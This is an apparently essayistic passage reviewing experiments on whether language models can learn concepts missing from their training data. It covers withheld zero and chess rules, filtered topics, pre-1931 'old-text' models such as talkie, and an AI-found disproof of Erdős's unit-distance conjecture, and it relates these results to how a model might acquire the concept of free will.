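The networks trained on games or orbits could not state what they had learned. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, on facts about five places with names like "City 50337". Each example gave the distance or direction between one of these places and another place, usually a real city at least 2,000 kilometres away. No example identified City 50337 as Paris, but together the examples determined its location.

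The researchers then asked the model questions such as "What city encodes to City 50337?" without showing it the distances again or letting it write out its reasoning. It named the right city 56% of the time on average. When asked about local food, with four wrong options from nearby countries, it gave the correct answer a 57% probability, compared with 20% for guessing. Putting up to 200 of the examples in a prompt, without fine-tuning, worked no better than the researchers' baseline. So the model probably combined the evidence during training, not while answering.

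In another task, each training document gave the result of a single coin flip, and the model had to learn how biased each coin was. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The probabilities the models gave the two answers identified the right coin for 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all eight versions of GPT-4. This shows that training can combine evidence from many documents that would each be of little use alone.

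When the hidden city was Ankara, however, GPT-3.5 tended to answer Istanbul, even after the researchers added distances to nearby Turkish cities. It also had trouble telling Paris from a small French town. The model chose a place that was more prominent in its earlier training over the one that fit the evidence. A model working out free will from stories might make a similar mistake and settle on a more familiar, related concept, such as obedience or usefulness.

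The model also did much worse when the hidden thing had no label. In one task, each example used one of two arithmetic rules, such as "subtract 1" or "multiply by 3", without stating which, and the model later had to identify the pair from a list of options. It did better than the baseline but still poorly. In the city task, the label "City 50337" had already marked out a single thing to identify, much like one of Carey's placeholders. A text without the phrase "free will" might not provide such a label.

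GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both. Fine-tuning may have such broad effects because it works largely by steering the model towards a general idea it already has. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) found that adding a learned pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity could make it behave like a fine-tuned model in a variety of tasks. For the city task, adding the pattern wherever the city's code name appeared was enough. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) also notes that models can describe a behaviour they have learned from examples, even if the examples never describe it.

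### Naming a known thing and forming a new concept

GPT-3.5 already had the concept of Paris, including its country, its location on the map and what people eat there, so it only had to connect that concept to a new label. If a model has concepts of 50,000 places, choosing one takes log₂ 50,000, or about 16 bits. By Rule and Piantadosi's measure, GPT-3.5 had almost all of the concept before the experiment began.

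The same experiment would be easy to run with free will. Someone could fine-tune an ordinary model on thousands of stories in which certain actions have "feature 50337", then ask it what the feature is. If the model answered that these actions were done freely, it would have inferred something that no story said. But it would have matched the stories to a concept it had already learned from human writing, so the result could easily be misread as evidence that it had acquired the concept from the stories.

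Othello-GPT comes closer to forming something new. It started with random weights, so the lists of moves could not have activated an existing idea of a board. But it formed something narrow. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) argues that the evidence shows a learned representation that plays a role in prediction, and does not show whether the network could work out another game's rules from examples. A concept of free will would need to do more than help a model predict who gets soup. It should also help the model judge an unfamiliar excuse or explain why a sleepwalker isn't to blame.

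Indirect evidence could plausibly teach a model the difference between staying away and being prevented from coming, because that difference changes how thousands of stories end. The model would be more likely to learn it in a general form if the stories were so varied that simpler ways of predicting their endings failed. Even if the model had no word for the difference, an experimenter could test whether it used the difference in new cases, as long as the test didn't rely on the model naming it.

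Learning to predict text helps much less with the philosophical part of the concept. On Alexander of Aphrodisias's view, Daniel could have left the party even if everything up to that moment had been the same. A compatibilist may deny this and still expect Nora to shout. If the text contains no arguments about this question, both views lead to the same predicted endings, so a model can't use prediction error to choose between them. To reach Alexander's idea, or the worry about determinism that goes with it, a model would have to reason about what it had learned.

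## Experiments that withhold a skill or a number

The most direct way to test whether a model needs to be taught something is to leave it out of training and see what the model does. The grammar-filtering studies did this with expressions such as "let alone". Two studies from 2026 left out the number zero and the chess rule that a player in check must get out of it. Neither is a philosophical idea, but questions about both have correct answers, so the researchers could measure how much a model had learned from the rest of its training.

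Giving a concept an unfamiliar name doesn't withhold it. In *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the names of 1,000 ordinary concepts, such as dog and love, with invented ones and trained models on statements about the renamed concepts. As with City 50337, the models had already learned these concepts under their usual names.

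### Arithmetic without zero

Zeng and colleagues trained networks on addition and subtraction problems with two to four single-digit numbers, such as "4+9−8+8=13". No training problem had a 0 to the left of the equals sign or an answer of 0, so problems like "2+6+0" and "3−3" never appeared. After training on 10,000 problems, the networks had to solve 1,000 problems of these missing kinds.

The main network was the size of GPT-2, with 124 million weights. Carey, Spelke and other psychologists have suggested that language helps children reach new number concepts, so some networks first learned to predict English text, while others started with random weights.

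The models became good at problems like those in training, but none became more accurate on problems with zero in 50,000 training steps, whether or not they had been trained on English first.

The researchers then added between 1 and 1,024 problems containing zero to the training set. With 64 of them, the network that had been trained on English solved more than 60% of the test problems, and with 1,024 it solved more than 90%. Training repeated each problem about 160 times. On average, the network trained on English needed 48.5% fewer examples (95% confidence interval, 41% to 56%) to do as well as one that hadn't been.

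The network learned a good deal about zero from 64 examples, so it must have been able to express zero, in Fodor's sense, from the start. It just hadn't learned about zero from practice with the other numbers.

### What the experiment withheld

To keep arithmetic out of the English text, Zeng and colleagues wrote numbers below a million as words, so that "100%" became "one hundred percent". They then removed every document that still contained mathematical symbols or other characters that don't belong in ordinary prose, which left 45.1% of the documents. To check the filtering, they measured how well the networks predicted sums before any arithmetic training. The network trained on the filtered text did much worse than one trained on unfiltered text, as expected if the filtering had worked.

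This procedure would not have removed the words "zero" and "nothing", and turning digits into words probably added more instances of "zero". The network could have read that the temperature fell to zero or that a shop had nothing left. Dates and times also stayed in, including ones with the digit 0. Zeng and colleagues ask whether the network used what it had learned about words like "nothing" when it learned zero, but they leave the question open.

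The arithmetic training set also included the symbol 0, in problems such as "5+5=10", and 0 made up 2.5% of the tokens that the networks learned to predict. The experiment therefore withheld zero as a number to add, subtract or get as an answer, but not the symbol or the idea of having none of something.

People once had a similar gap in their arithmetic. According to Quanta Magazine's *How the Human Brain Contends With the Strangeness of Zero* (2024), Babylonian traders about 2,500 years ago pressed two slanted wedges into clay to mark an empty place in a number, which let them tell 50 from 505. Roughly a thousand years later, in 628, the Indian mathematician Brahmagupta defined zero as a number.

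Children seem to go through similar stages. *Differential Development of Children’s Understanding of the Cardinality of Small Numbers* describes evidence that they first learn to identify the symbol for zero, then learn that it means "nothing", and only later treat it as a number. In an experiment discussed in *Absence perception and the philosophy of zero*, children who correctly used "none" when the last cube had gone still said repeatedly that one was smaller than zero. So a network could have learned a lot about "nothing" from English and still have had to learn to treat zero as a number.

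Language may not be the only way to acquire the concept of zero. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* notes that bees trained to order small numbers of items ranked an empty display below one item without any training on empty displays. It also reports that an image-recognition network had developed units that responded to empty sets before any training on number. A network trained only on text has no images to help it in this way.

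### Was it a fair test?

The test combined two tasks. To solve "2+6+0", a network had to use 0 as a number to be added, but during training 0 had appeared only as the last digit of an answer. A person who had seen 0 only in 10 and 20 might also have to guess.

"3−3" is a fairer question because every symbol in it is familiar. The training problems also left a visible gap between 1 and −1, since 5−3 is 2, 4−3 is 1 and 2−3 is −1. In the one training run whose errors Zeng and colleagues analysed, 59% of the wrong answers to such problems were −1 and another 12% were 1, as if there were no whole number between them. When 0 was on the left, about three quarters of the network's errors matched the answer to the same problem with 4 or 5 in place of the 0.

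Zeng and colleagues also tested two public models with about a billion weights each, Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1B. Both had read ordinary text full of numbers, so the researchers gave them new symbols for the digits and for plus, minus and equals, then trained them on the same problems. These models couldn't use the new zero either, although Llama-3.2-1B had learned from up to 9 trillion tokens of web text and code. Failing this test therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the concept of zero, because the model may have the concept and not connect it to the new symbol.

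All the networks also had to answer immediately. A model that could first write "three take away three leaves nothing" might do better. Zeng and colleagues suggest trying this, and point out that larger models might behave differently. Their result is good evidence about small networks that answer in one step, but weak evidence about a large model that can reason in writing.

Small networks can handle something that behaves like zero if their training prepares them for it. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer network on lists of facts such as "dc = c". The letters stood for different things in each list. Each list came from mathematical systems that contain an identity element, which leaves everything it combines with unchanged, as 0 does in addition. After seeing "dc = c", the network could correctly answer that "dp" is *p*. It got 99% of such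 problems right after 50 facts and all of them after 100.

But that network had seen identity elements throughout its training, under many different letters, so it only had to work out which letter was the identity this time. Zeng's networks never saw an identity element, however much they trained on 1 to 9.

### Why some missing digits were easier

Zeng and colleagues repeated the experiment with each digit from 1 to 9 left out in turn. A missing 5 could still appear in an answer like 15. The networks did best with 4, 5 and 6 and worst with 0, 1 and 9. In base 8, which has only the digits 0 to 7, the digit 7 became one of the hardest.

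Their explanation is that networks can interpolate but not extrapolate. A network that has learned how 4 and 6 behave can place 5 between them, but a digit at the end of the range has neighbours on only one side. In support, they found that the network's internal representation of a missing middle digit closely resembled those of more digits than the representation of a missing end digit did. Zero has −1 below it, but the networks received −1 as a minus sign followed by a 1, so there was no single symbol below zero to compare it with.

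This makes zero look less special than Zeng and colleagues suggest. They think 9 was hard because of its role in carrying, and 1 because it often appears in the tens column, but they concede that the pattern is stronger than these explanations would predict. Zero may have been hard because it is at the end of the range of digits rather than because it stands for nothing. The middle digits are more like Hume's missing shade of blue, since they have neighbors on both sides, though the networks filled the gap only roughly. When 5 was left out, most of the wrong answers to problems containing it were the answers the network would have given if the 5 were a 6.

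If concepts in text work the same way, a model should fill in a concept more easily when it lies between two others. Recklessness, for example, lies between carelessness and intent, and a model that knew both might infer that something belongs between them. It isn't obvious where free will would fit. The ordinary distinction between staying at a party and breaking down on a hill is close to many other concepts, such as ability, permission and force. The idea that someone could have acted differently even if everything beforehand had been the same is close to few, and seems more like a digit at the edge.

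### Chess without replies to check

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, withheld many skills, but their chess experiments are the easiest to follow. A player whose king is under attack is in check, and the only legal moves are those that end the check by moving the king, capturing the attacker or blocking the attack. The models learned from lists of moves in real online games, and about 7% of the positions were checks.

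They withheld this skill in two ways. In the first, which they call target thinning, they left every move in the text but skipped the usual weight updates for some or all of the replies to check. When they skipped the updates for all of them, the model still received the replies as input for predicting later moves, but training never corrected its predictions of the replies themselves.

The second way is to remove every game that contains a check. This is closer to removing a concept from a text, but it also removes a lot of other chess. Only 9.1% of the games had no check, and they averaged 43 moves, compared with 70 for the rest. Removing every document that mentions blame would cause a similar problem.

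Models trained only on chess games without a check did surprisingly well when first tested on a position with one. Among the legal replies, the one they rated most likely was the move the human had played in 65% to 68% of games. The figure was 68% to 71% for models with ordinary training, and would be 29% for picking a legal reply at random.

That comparison leaves out the illegal moves, which were the main problem. The models that had never seen a check gave 45% to 52% of their probability to legal replies, compared with 85% to 91% for those with ordinary training. Marosi and Antal examined the mistakes more closely in a thinned model with 64 million weights, which had read replies to check but never trained on them. It could choose a sensible move, but it put 48% of its probability on moves that would have been legal if the king hadn't been in check, compared with 2% for a model with ordinary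 training.

The models that had never seen a check had still learned part of the rule. Marosi and Antal found pairs of positions in which the same piece had the same two possible moves, but a different one was legal on each board. A model that always ranked the same move higher would be right on only one board. The smallest of these models ranked the legal move higher on both boards in 65% of pairs and the largest in 78%, compared with 93% to 97% for models with ordinary training. The first two figures fall to 57% and 72% if each game counts towards only one pair.

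They probably learned this from related positions. Even when nobody is in check, a player may not make a move that exposes their own king to check, so games without a check still contain evidence that kings must stay safe. Marosi and Antal tested this by also skipping training on positions where a player could make this mistake. Their estimate of how much the rest of chess contributed to the skill fell by 63%. Skipping random groups of positions reduced it by only 33% or 19%, roughly in proportion to the number skipped.

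### How much the rest of the games teach

Marosi and Antal wrote a simple formula for combining what a model learns from replies to check with what it learns from everything else. For a given position, take the odds of a legal reply, which is the probability the model gives to legal moves divided by the probability it gives to moves that leave the king under attack. If *f* is the fraction of replies included in training, then

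odds(*f*) = *f* × odds(1) + (1 − *f*) × odds(0)

Here odds(1) comes from a model trained on all the replies and odds(0) from a model trained on none. All the models must predict the rest of chess equally well.

Suppose odds(1) is 40 and odds(0) is 1, round numbers whose ratio is close to one that Marosi and Antal measured partway through training. If training includes a tenth of the replies, the odds are 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 1, or 4.9.

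| Replies included in training | Odds of a legal reply | Probability of a legal reply |
|---|---|---|
| All | 40 | 98% |
| 10% | 4.9 | 83% |
| 1% | 1.39 | 58% |
| None | 1 | 50% |

The probabilities in the table ignore moves of any other kind. With 1% of the replies, most of the odds still come from the rest of the games, but with 10%, most come from the replies. A small leak can therefore contribute more to the odds than all the other training data.

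The formula predicted the results for 15 thinned chess models very accurately, and worked fairly well for a model with 7 billion weights that had trained on only 30% of the statements of countries' capitals. It was less accurate for six skills in other material, including Othello and strings of brackets, and badly wrong for one of them, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a general law of learning. Nobody has measured either kind of odds for free will.

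The chess results are also evidence that a better model will not fill the gap by itself. Odds(0) was about an eighth of odds(1) early in training and about a seventieth later. The models that had never trained on replies improved a little, but the others improved much faster.

### Learning the missing skill later

Marosi and Antal then put the missing replies back into training and measured how much more data the models needed before they gave 60% of their probability to legal moves. The most advanced version of each model needed only 0.10% to 0.78% as much data as a model of the same size trained from random weights. These figures exclude 50 preparatory training steps, which contained none of the missing replies but got the training process running again. Including those steps raises the range to 3.1% to 7.5%.

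As the 64-million-weight model learned from the examples to answer checks, its ranking of the legal replies hardly changed. Training on other positions had already taught it which replies were good, and the examples taught it that it had to choose one of them.

To test whether a well-trained model learns any rule quickly, Marosi and Antal made up a scrambled rule, which used a fixed code to replace each correct reply with a different move. The code was consistent, so a model could learn it, but the new moves had nothing to do with saving the king. Models starting from random weights needed almost the same amount of data for both rules. Models that already knew the rest of chess needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for the scrambled rule as for the real one. They still learned the scrambled rule faster than models starting from random weights, so part of the benefit of knowing chess was general,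 but much of it came from knowledge that fitted the real rule.

Models could also learn too narrow a rule. Marosi and Antal gave a model trained on games without checks 3,072 replies to checks by a knight, which can't be blocked because knights jump over other pieces. The probability the model gave to legal moves rose from 57% to 90% in new knight checks, but fell from 39% to 35% in positions where blocking was the only legal reply. The model had learned how to respond to knights, but not the general rule that any move is acceptable if it ends the attack. A model that learned from a few dozen cases that illness excuses people might similarly fail to excuse someone who was locked in a cellar.

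A model's score before it saw the examples was also a poor guide to how quickly it would learn from them. One model learned to write molecules as strings of characters but never trained on the digits that close a ring of atoms. It gave the right digit a probability of 0.04%, which rose to 36% after two training steps with the digits restored. When models all scored near the bottom, their scores predicted which would learn faster barely better than chance. The performance of a model of the same size, at the same stage, that had trained on the missing material was a better guide. Two models could therefore both fail a question about free will even though one was much closer to having the concept.

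### Filtered subjects and a programming language

Developers already filter training text to keep models from learning things that people could misuse, so other researchers have measured how quickly models regain what was filtered out. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data. Their largest model then predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. However, Marosi and Antal note that less than 0.2% of the original amount of training was enough to restore the lost ability.

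Filtering keeps knowledge out of a model rather than hiding it there, but the remaining data makes that knowledge easier to learn later. Marosi and Antal found that chess models that had never trained on replies to check needed 5 to 20 times as much data to learn the skill as models that had learned it and then lost it through further training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports a similar difference. A model that had "unlearned" some material recovered it within 50 training steps, while one trained on strictly filtered text needed 350.

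Marosi and Antal's largest filtering experiment used a model with 7 billion weights, much closer in size to the models people use. They removed 97% of the text about Rust, a programming language. The filtered model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. When they restored the missing text, the filtered model closed half of this gap with 2.1% of the data the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy.

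That figure overstates the reduction, because the filter had let some Rust through. Counting the Rust it had already read, the model needed 28% as much as the unfiltered model. Marosi and Antal also trained smaller models after removing all the text that their labels identified as astronomy, Rust or Chinese. Eleven of the 12 closed half of the gap with 1.9% to 7.5% of the usual amount of text on the subject, so the reduction doesn't depend on leaks of that size.

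The ability to use Rust came back more slowly. Before the missing text was restored, 18% of the filtered model's short programs compiled, meaning the computer accepted them as valid code, compared with 45% of the unfiltered model's. When the filtered model had closed three quarters of the gap in predicting terms, still only about a sixth of its programs compiled. That share reached 37% after more than ten times as much additional training. A model newly trained on text about free will might similarly learn the vocabulary well before it could judge a difficult case.

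### How far this carries over to free will

In both studies, training on other material prepared the models to learn something they hadn't been taught, and they learned it quickly once they saw examples. But those examples showed zero in use or contained correct replies to check, so learning from them is closer to recognition than to derivation. The models that had never seen a check came closest to derivation, but they still gave about half of their probability to illegal moves.

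The results suggest that someone could quickly teach free will to a model that had never read about it. Rule and Piantadosi's *R*, the information a learner must still get from outside, might be small for a model that had read thousands of stories about people being late. The 64 problems with zero and the few steps of chess are rough measures of the same kind. They also show that a little leakage could spoil a test. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) found such leakage in grammar, where phrases such as "those products" survived because the filter's list of nouns didn't include "products".

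The chess rule has a good deal in common with the everyday part of free will. A check takes away some of a player's moves, much as a breakdown takes away a driver's chance of getting home by six. Both change what happens next, so a model can learn about them by predicting moves or the endings of stories. Games without a check contain other evidence that kings must stay safe. Similarly, stories without blame may contain other evidence about what people can and can't do, such as someone trying a locked door and then climbing through a window.

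But the rules of chess define exactly which moves are legal, and nobody has a list of the actions that are up to a person. If a model gave an unusual answer about free will, a researcher couldn't look up whether it had made a mistake or found a better version of the concept.

Zero is more like the philosophical part of free will. People had words for having none of something for centuries before anyone treated "none" as a number that follows the same rules as the others. According to Frede, people likewise held one another responsible long before anyone explained this by saying that they had a free will. In both cases, the new idea let people reason about something they already did.

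However, arithmetic gives a stronger hint than stories do that a concept is missing. Anyone who can subtract will eventually try 3−3 and find that no number from 1 upwards is the answer. Stories in which people shout at some latecomers and feed others soup make sense as they are, so they need not raise a similar question. A model would have to generate the question of why the shouting was fair without prompting, and neither study gave its models a chance to work through questions of their own.

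## Old-text models, new mathematics and ideas later than the training text

Researchers can also withhold an idea by training a model only on text published before anyone had the idea. Such models are called old-text models, or vintage models. With this method, researchers don't have to search every document for traces of the idea. For example, a cutoff at the end of 1899 excludes all writing about relativity, including the textbooks, films and jokes that mention it in passing.

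Telling a modern model to ignore everything after 1899 would take much less work than training one on old text, but *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that this doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only causally connected to the question. For example, a modern model asked to play a London banker in 1913 and advise a client on German bonds might tell the client to sell because of the coming war, without ever mentioning the war.

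### Hassabis's proposal and the Einstein Test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known test of this kind at an AI summit in India in February 2026. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes his plan to train a system "only on knowledge available up to 1911" and see whether it arrives at general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. He said a system that could do this would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* quotes another version, in which he asks whether a system that plays Go at champion level could have invented Go. He thought current systems were a long way from that.

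The year the training text stops determines what such a test can show. *AI提不出下一个“王的猜想”* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, recounts that Einstein realised in 1907 that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. He soon published the idea, so a model trained on physics journals up to 1911 would already have been given it. The model would still have to find the equations, which took Einstein until 1915, and that would be a remarkable achievement. But Zahavy thinks a language model can't supply the earlier idea, which came from imagining a falling man. Testing that would require training text that stops before 1907.

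Five researchers published a more detailed procedure, called the Einstein Test, in May 2026. A committee of experts would choose a past discovery without telling the system's developers which one, and assemble everything known before it. The testers would train the system on this material and give it the problem that scientists faced at the time. For special relativity, this might be explaining how light behaves. The system could then request experiments, and the experts would supply any result that people could have obtained with the equipment of the period. The system would pass if it produced a theory formally equivalent to the historical one, or a better one.

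The five researchers worry most about leaks in the training material and about the wording of the problem. Testers who know the answer may mention in the problem the one fact that turned out to matter, even though scientists at the time had no reason to pick it out from hundreds of others.

### Physics from before 1900

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has tried a small version of the experiment. He trained a model with 3.3 billion weights, Machina Mirabilis, on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. Claude Opus 5 was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, over 400 times as much, according to Anthropic's public summary of its training content. Hla wanted to know whether his model could arrive at quantum mechanics and special and general relativity, so he described observations that led physicists to these theories and asked it for an explanation.

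One of them was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. If light were simply a wave, brighter light should throw the electrons out with more energy. In fact it throws out more electrons, each with no more energy than before, and light below a certain frequency throws out none at all, however bright it is. Einstein explained this in 1905 by supposing that light delivers its energy in separate packets, each the size of Planck's unit *hν*, which grows with the frequency. An electron that absorbs one packet and spends an amount *W* on escaping from the metal has at most

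*E* = *hν* − *W*

left over. Brighter light contains more packets, but each packet has the same energy. If *hν* is less than *W*, no electron gets out.

The model Machina Mirabilis once suggested that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses, according to 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a report in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily. This sounds like Einstein's idea, but it leaves out the link between a pulse's energy and the light's frequency, which gives Einstein's idea its explanatory power. The model may also have been repeating an old theory, since Hooke and Huygens had described light as pulses in the seventeenth century and Newton had described it as particles. A near-miss like this is hard to interpret without checking what the training text already contained.

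Most answers weren't close to correct. 张 reports that the model produced plausible language about physics without grasping how the phenomena were related, and usually seemed to imitate the style of its sources. Hla himself doubted that the better answers showed any real understanding.

The prompts also gave the model a lot of help. Hla supplied the lift thought experiment, so if the model had concluded that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, it would have been following Einstein's reasoning from a starting point it was given. His prompts also listed the assumptions that might be wrong. If a prompt says that one of four beliefs about light must be wrong, and one of them is that light carries energy continuously, a model that picks at random will be right a quarter of the time. Physicists in 1900 had no such list, and had to consider that the mistake might be in a belief so familiar that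 nobody had written it down.

Modern language models helped train Machina Mirabilis and graded its answers. A grader that has been trained on relativity will tend to give higher scores to answers that resemble it. If training rewards those answers, some information about relativity reaches the model even though its pretraining text includes no modern physics books. Each score carries little information, as Turing's argument about rewards implies, but thousands of scores could be enough to make the model favour "pulses" over "waves". Because the model had this help, its few good answers are less impressive and its many bad answers count more against it.

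### A model from 1930

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger old-text model that appeared in April 2026. It has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They chose this cutoff because earlier works are out of copyright in the United States.

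Levine and colleagues suggest asking talkie for inventions later than its training text, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the abstract computing machine that Turing described in 1936. So far they have published an easier test of whether models trained on pre-1931 text can write Python, a programming language that appeared about sixty years later. The prompts included several example programs because the training text contained no Python.

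The models solved only a small share of the problems, even though each had 100 attempts at every problem and one success was enough. This scoring is generous, since a model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of solving the problem at least once. All the correct programs were either a single simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to an example in the prompt.

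In talkie's most interesting success, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie had to write the function that decodes it. It copied the first function and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that talkie understands inverse functions, and it may. But the idea that subtraction undoes addition is clear in arithmetic books from before 1931, so it was already in talkie's training text. The result is useful evidence that talkie can apply a familiar idea in an unfamiliar notation.

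Talkie's output also included facts from after 1930. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed laws from his New Deal. The 13-billion-weight version can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues describe old-text models as "contamination-free by construction", but this holds only if every document has the right date. Libraries sometimes record the wrong year, and a Victorian novel may come with a modern introduction. The filter for talkie's training text looked for short word sequences that indicated a later date, but it missed some.

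A common check would not have revealed this. Levine and colleagues took nearly 5,000 descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and measured how badly talkie predicted each one, using much the same penalty as in training. Talkie did worse on events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, as expected of a model that hasn't read about them. But an average over thousands of events can look right even when a few dozen documents about Roosevelt have slipped into the training text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which presents a model called TypewriterLM, makes the same point about its own test on 2,344 events. It therefore also tests the model with direct questions about each event, since a correct answer about anything after 1913 points to a leak.

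Modern ideas can also enter a model through post-training. To avoid this, Levine and colleagues took questions and answers from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and guides to letter-writing. They then trained talkie using Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings of how well it followed instructions, which raised its average rating from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. After this stage, an earlier, smaller version of talkie wrote in the numbered lists common in modern chatbots' answers. If a judge that scored only helpfulness could pass on this habit, it could presumably pass on some of its assumptions about choice and blame as well.

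### Is the text too old or the model too small?

Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of talkie, with the same design and amount of computation but on text from the web. If both models fail a test, the old text probably isn't the cause. The two models did about equally well on tests of basic language understanding and numeracy, but talkie did worse on tests of knowledge. About half of that gap disappeared when the researchers left out questions that nobody could have answered in 1930.

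Bad scanning may explain some of the rest. Software had to transcribe the old pages from images, and its version of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* has Dorothy approaching the "Emerald Cit4". In a controlled comparison, models trained on text from standard scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on the same works transcribed by people. Simple automatic corrections raised this to 70%. Newer scanning software makes fewer mistakes, but it sometimes inserts modern facts, which is worse than a misspelling here because the training text is supposed to predate them.

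Old-text models are good at sounding like their period. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, finds that the base version of talkie assigns better probabilities to authentic period answers than the modern models compared with it in that part of the test. On knowledge questions, however, the chat version of talkie scored 22.6, while Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. A model that knows so little of what people knew in 1930 is unlikely to work out what they discovered soon afterward.

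This makes the failures weak evidence about language models in general. Suppose, with invented figures, that we think there is a 50% chance that a sufficiently capable model could derive relativity from old text. Suppose also that a model as small as Machina Mirabilis would fail 95% of the time if this is true and 99% of the time if it is false. Its failure then lowers our estimate only from 50% to about 49%. The failure of a much larger model would be much stronger evidence.

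Levine and colleagues planned to release an old-text model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, in the summer of 2026. In mid-September, their website still announced only the model with 13 billion weights, and *Time Machine Experiments*, from the same month, listed that model among the largest of its kind. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model like the original ChatGPT. Frontier models, the most capable ones available, learn from roughly ten times as much text, and the supply of old text is limited to what people wrote at the time.

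### A new answer about distances

Unlike old-text models, frontier models are trained on almost everything, so it is hard to find an idea missing from their training text. But that text can't contain a proof of an open problem, unless someone had already published one in an obscure journal. New mathematics therefore lets us test, without removing any text, whether a model can produce something its training text lacked.

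OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made about eighty years earlier. The conjecture concerns the largest number of pairs of points that can be exactly one unit apart among *n* points on a flat surface. A line of points spaced one unit apart gives *n* − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*, since most points have four neighbours and each pair involves two points.

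We can get more pairs one unit apart by shrinking the grid. The number 65 is the sum of two squares in two ways, 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a typical grid point has 16 others at a distance of √65. If we shrink the grid until that distance is one unit, we get about 8*n* pairs. For a grid of a million points, this raises the total from 1,998,000 to 7,920,144. Larger grids allow numbers that are the sum of two squares in more ways, but the advantage grows very slowly.

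| Arrangement of *n* points | Pairs one unit apart |
|---|---|
| Line | *n* − 1 |
| Square grid | about 2*n* |
| Square grid at the best scale | at least *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*), for some constant *C* |
| OpenAI's arrangement | at least *n*^(1 + *δ*), for some fixed *δ* above zero |
| Upper limit proved in 1984 | a constant times *n*^(4/3) |

As *n* grows, log log *n* grows, so the extra part of the exponent in the third row shrinks towards zero. Erdős conjectured that this would happen with every arrangement. The model found arrangements for which the extra part never falls below a fixed positive amount, *δ*. This disproves the conjecture, however small *δ* is. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that *δ* can be 0.014.

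The proof starts where Erdős did, with a square grid. Each point corresponds to a number *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. Mathematicians know many larger number systems of this kind, and each has a degree that measures roughly how complicated it is. The model let the degree increase with the number of points.

To see why this works, suppose that a system of degree proportional to *f* gives *N* = *A*ᶠ points and *B*ᶠ directions in which a step of one unit usually leads from one point to another. The number of pairs is then roughly

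*A*ᶠ × *B*ᶠ = *N*^(1 + log *B* / log *A*)

If *A* is 1,000 and *B* is 2, the exponent is about 1.1, however large *f* becomes. This simplification ignores steps that lead off the edge, so *B* has to be large enough to make up for them. It also assumes that *A* and *B* stay fixed. In many families of number systems, other quantities grow along with *f* and cancel the gain. The model avoided this by using infinite class field towers, which are endless sequences of number systems in which those quantities don't grow enough to cancel the gain.

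### A proof, a method or a concept

The proof was new but used mostly existing ingredients. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) checked and simplified the argument and traced the origins of its parts. Mathematicians had built suitable towers decades earlier and used them to design error-correcting codes and pack spheres tightly. They had also counted numbers of size 1 in a fixed number system. The trick for producing many such numbers resembles one that Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used for a different purpose. According to Alon and colleagues, the new ingredients include letting the degree grow without limit and the two lemmas that turn the number systems into points on a flat surface.

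Part of the model's written reasoning suggests how it reached the result. It moves from the observation that the points of an extremal arrangement might need numbers of enormous degree to the idea that this might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". This is the kind of change of view people mean by insight. But written reasoning isn't always a faithful record of how a model reached its answer, and outside mathematicians saw only an edited version, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*.

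Arul Shankar, one of the mathematicians who checked the proof, concluded that current models can have "original ingenious ideas". Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) reports that Daniel Litt called the proof the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself. Thomas Bloom asked whether the proof had taught mathematicians something about geometry and answered with a "moderated yes", because it shows that deep number theory is more useful for such problems than they had suspected.

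Several of them were also struck by the model's persistence. Most experts had believed Erdős and had spent more effort trying to prove the conjecture than to disprove it. A model can follow an unpromising route for as long as it takes, whereas a professor has other demands on their time. Persistence may therefore explain some of the apparent jump.

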